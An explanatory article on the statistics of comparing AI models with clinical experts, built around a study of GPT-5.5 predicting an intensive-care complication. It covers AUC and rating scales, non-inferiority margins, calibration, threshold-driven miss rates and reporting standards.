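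The researchers gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) and two specialists, with 14 and 16 years in intensive care, the same facts about each patient. Phase 1 used facts from day 1, phase 2 from days 1 and 3, and phase 3 from days 1, 3 and 5. The model gave a probability from 0% to 100%, while the specialists chose one of four bands: 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% or 76–100%. Three other doctors, who didn't see the predictions, judged that 60 patients had had the complication and 141 had not. The main analysis excluded 15 patients about whom they couldn't decide.

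The main test was whether the model's AUC was non-inferior to a specialist's, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance, here 0.10. Using its full probability scale, the model was non-inferior to both specialists in all three phases. Ay and colleagues then sorted its probabilities into the specialists' four bands and repeated the test.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
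| AUC, specialist 1 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.764 |
| AUC, specialist 2 | 0.712 | 0.725 | 0.738 |
| AUC, model, full scale | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.747 |
| AUC, model, four bands | 0.666 | 0.688 | 0.724 |
| Model in four bands minus specialist 1 (95% interval) | −0.058 (−0.109 to −0.012) | −0.040 (−0.098 to 0.013) | −0.040 (−0.086 to 0.012) |
| Model in four bands minus specialist 2 (95% interval) | −0.046 (−0.105 to 0.010) | −0.036 (−0.098 to 0.023) | −0.014 (−0.069 to 0.041) |

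In phase 1, the intervals now extended past −0.10, so the model was no longer shown to be non-inferior to either specialist. Ay and colleagues describe non-inferiority as "not demonstrated", which is correct but understates the result for specialist 1. The whole interval for that comparison is below zero, so the model ranked patients significantly worse than specialist 1 on the same scale. In phase 2, the model passed the non-inferiority test by only 0.002.

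The rise in the model's AUC from phase 1 to phase 3 was probably not a real improvement either. The complication had already appeared in 16 patients by day 5, so the later data could contain signs of it. Among patients without it at day 5, the model's AUC was 0.706 in phase 1 and 0.710 in phase 3. The study also excluded 13 patients who had died or been declared brain-dead before day 5, and the 15 undecided patients were among the sickest, so the results don't apply to the worst cases.

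### Why a fine scale can raise an AUC

Someone who can choose only four answers creates many ties between sick and healthy patients. A finer scale breaks them, and if it puts the sick patient higher more often than not, the AUC goes up:

gain in AUC = share of pairs within one band × (share of those pairs that the fine scale ranks correctly − ½).

In phase 1, using exact percentages instead of bands gave the model a gain of 0.703 − 0.666 = 0.037. Pairing each of the 60 patients who had the complication with each of the 141 who did not gives 8,460 pairs. If two fifths of these pairs fell within one band, the exact percentages had to rank only about 59% of them correctly to produce that gain. Had the percentages been random within each band, the gain would have averaged zero. The exact percentages therefore add information, but only the model had the chance to use the finer scale.

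Ay and colleagues also averaged the two specialists' answers, which increased the number of possible values from four to seven. The average had a phase 1 AUC of 0.741, higher than either specialist's. Some of the improvement comes from the finer scale and some from the specialists' errors cancelling out.

The study's full-scale test favours the model, while its four-band test may slightly favour the specialists. The specialists knew the bands when they answered and could use them to separate patients, whereas the researchers sorted the model's percentages into bands afterwards. The simple solution is to ask both the specialists and the model for a percentage.

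### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

To test for a difference, an analyst checks whether the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. If it does, the result is "not significant", and many researchers then describe the model and the experts as equal. But a small study has wide intervals, so it can fail to detect even a large difference. To test for non-inferiority, the analyst checks whether the whole interval lies above the negative of the non-inferiority margin, and a small study usually fails this test.

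Castelo Branco and colleagues mention a study in which radiologists' AUC was 0.710 without AI help and 0.844 with it, a large improvement that was not statistically significant (p = 0.146). In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that o1-preview "performed comparably" to doctors on six difficult cases. Its score was 20.2 points higher, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so the data were compatible with anything from no advantage to a very large one.

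The same problem affects larger reviews. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) combined 83 studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*. According to *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, they found AI models 15.8 points less accurate than expert doctors, but not significantly different from non-experts (a difference of 0.6 points, p = 0.93). That 0.6-point difference and its p-value imply a confidence interval of roughly 13 points either way, too wide to establish that the models and the non-experts were equal. Of the 16 articles reviewed in *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, seven claimed non-inferiority after testing only for a difference and finding none.

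A model can also be significantly worse than specialists and still pass a non-inferiority test. In phase 1, Ay and colleagues' model, scored on its full scale, had an AUC 0.038 below that of the specialists' average. The interval for the difference ran from −0.075 to −0.0002, so the difference was significant, but the model was non-inferior at a margin of 0.10.

So the claim depends heavily on the margin. Specialist 1's phase 1 AUC of 0.724 is 0.224 above chance, and a margin of 0.10 would let a model lose almost half of that. Doctors already grade these patients on admission with simple scales, and two come well within 0.10 of the specialists. The WFNS grade had an AUC of 0.683, and a score for brain swelling on a scan had 0.716.

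Ay and colleagues defend their margin by citing a stroke study that used the same one and noting that the model would only assist doctors. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, a study of breast screening, rejected the traditional margin of 10 percentage points for sensitivity and specificity and used 5, which it said might still be too large. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (2026) also used 5. These margins don't transfer directly to AUC, which is a different scale. But if Ay and colleagues had used 0.05, the model would have passed only one of its six main tests, even with its full scale.

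Researchers often don't justify the margin they choose. Of the 168 trial reports from major medical journals reviewed in *Non-inferiority trials*, 98% stated a margin and 45% justified it. Even a well-justified margin on the AUC doesn't test calibration. Assessor B, whose probabilities were far too high, would be non-inferior to the perfectly calibrated A at any margin, because their AUCs are identical.

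### A low miss rate from a cautious threshold

The model and the specialists also labelled each patient's risk low, moderate or high. Ay and colleagues use "false reassurance" for cases where a patient labelled "low" goes on to have the complication. The model had the lowest rate of false reassurance in every phase.

| Patients with the complication labelled low risk | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
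|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Specialist 1 | 9 of 60 | 7 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Specialist 2 | 14 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The model missed fewer cases than the specialists because it called fewer people low risk, which doesn't show better judgement. Among patients who never had the complication, the model labelled 30.5% low risk, while the specialists labelled about 53% low risk. Either specialist could have missed fewer cases by using the label less.

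Whether the model's caution is worthwhile depends on how burdensome a false alarm is. In an average phase, the model withheld the "low" label from about 32 more healthy patients than a specialist did, but it missed about four fewer cases than specialist 1 and eight fewer than specialist 2. That is roughly seven extra false alarms per extra case caught compared with specialist 1, and four compared with specialist 2. By the net benefit measure, the caution is worthwhile if doctors would monitor a patient closely at a risk below about 12% when the comparison is with specialist 1, or 20% when it is with specialist 2. Such a dangerous complication may justify the extra monitoring and scans, but perhaps not in a hospital short of beds.

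The model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. In phase 1 the calibration intercept was −0.04, so its average prediction was about right. By phase 3 the intercept was −0.35, meaning its predicted odds were about 1.4 times too high. The calibration slopes ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, but with only 60 cases the phase 1 interval ran from 0.44 to 1.18. The Brier scores, 0.183 to 0.189, were modestly better than the 0.210 from predicting the base rate of 29.9% for every patient.

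Ay and colleagues also warn that about a quarter of the model's predictions were wrong when its stated confidence was 75% or more. That is close to the error rate a user should expect at that level of confidence. The worse fault is poor discrimination, since the model's average confidence was about 74% for correct predictions and 73% for wrong ones.

### Experts can be badly calibrated

A model's probabilities can match those of humans and still be far from correct. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 American clinicians who, in an earlier survey, had estimated the chance of disease in five cases before and after a test result. An expert panel had derived reference probabilities from published research. The researchers gave GPT-4 each case 100 times.

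| Case | Reference probability | GPT-4, median | Clinicians, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before testing | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive test | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive test | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, after a positive test | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary infection, before testing | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive test | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
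| Basic statistics question, after a positive test | 2% | 2% | 95% |

On the heart case, GPT-4 performed at human level, but both it and the clinicians were wrong by a factor of at least six. On the statistics question, the clinicians made a classic base-rate error by treating a positive test as near-proof of a very rare disease. The urinary case was misleading because the patient had bacteria but no symptoms. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4 did not.

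GPT-4's estimates had a smaller average error than the clinicians' before testing and after a negative result, partly because they varied less. On the urinary case before testing, its median estimate was further from the truth than the clinicians', but its average error was smaller, at 26 points against their 32. When Brodeur and colleagues gave the same cases to o1-preview, it did about as well as GPT-4 overall and much better on the heart case. These models are old, but the human benchmark is weak whichever model is tested.

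### What each claim needs as evidence

The same study can support several claims if its designers collect the right answers from both sides.

| Claim | What the model and the experts must both give | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks cases as well | A score for every case, on the same scale | An interval for the difference in AUC that stays above a justified margin |
| Estimates risk as well | A probability for every case | A calibration plot for each side, and a Brier or log score that is no worse by more than a justified margin |
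| Decides as well | The action they would take, with the model's threshold fixed in advance | Net benefit, or sensitivity and specificity, no worse by more than a justified margin, and preferably a trial that measures what happens to patients |

For every row, the model and the experts must answer the same cases, and the analysis must pair their answers. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* combined eight studies, giving an AUC of 0.93 for AI and 0.85 for clinicians. The reviewers advised caution partly because the studies lacked formal paired tests.

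Claims about risk or decisions also need realistic cases. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) recommend studying consecutive patients, because clinics see many unclear cases that a hand-picked set may leave out. They also recommend calculating the sample size beforehand and reporting intervals as well as p-values. If users will see only a yes or a no, sensitivity and specificity at a preset threshold should take precedence over the AUC. Calibration matters if a clinician will see a probability or if a probability will determine the next step.

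McKinney and colleagues also point researchers to TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for reporting medical studies of language models. Ay and colleagues followed it, and their careful reporting lets readers see how much the result depends on the scale.

Outside medicine, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for how AI developers report tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. If a report includes a human baseline, it should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their scores, their working conditions and any differences between their test and the model's. If there is no baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

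Many benchmarks lack a human baseline or omit basic details of how people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 49 had a human baseline. Of those 49, only one stated a time limit and only one stated the screen resolution. Without such details, readers can't tell whether people had enough time or could see the images clearly.

### Experts who never state a probability

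One objection is that experts are seldom asked for probabilities. Radiologists recommend biopsies and surgeons operate without writing down a percentage, so asking them for one may test an unfamiliar skill instead of their expertise. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* makes a related criticism of reader studies that collect scores from 1 to 100. When the scores don't match the categories doctors use, an ROC curve drawn from them includes thresholds that nobody applies in a clinic. Ay and colleagues used four bands partly to reflect real practice and to avoid tiring the specialists.

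Researchers can show that a model decides as well as a surgeon by comparing what each would do and counting the results, without asking the surgeon for a probability. The study's claim should then be about decisions. If nobody asked the experts for probabilities, the study can't show that the model estimates risk as well as they do.

If patients and doctors will read a model's percentages, researchers have to check them against outcomes, regardless of how well experts estimate risk. Matching experts would be a poor substitute for this check, since the clinicians estimated 70% for a risk of at most 11%.

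Experts can also give more information than the objection assumes. The 553 clinicians gave percentages, as professional forecasters routinely do. Even rough bands allow a rough check, because between 26% and 50% of the patients a specialist puts in the 26–50% band should have the complication. Ay and colleagues instead replaced each band with its midpoint and treated the specialists' calibration as exploratory. Reporting the number of patients and complications in each band would have let readers check the specialists' original estimates.

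When experts judge without numbers, a validated calculator may be a better comparison for the model, which may outperform the experts and still do worse than a formula they could have used. Ferreira Santos and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than half of clinicians regularly used formal risk calculators and unaided judgement tended to underestimate risk.
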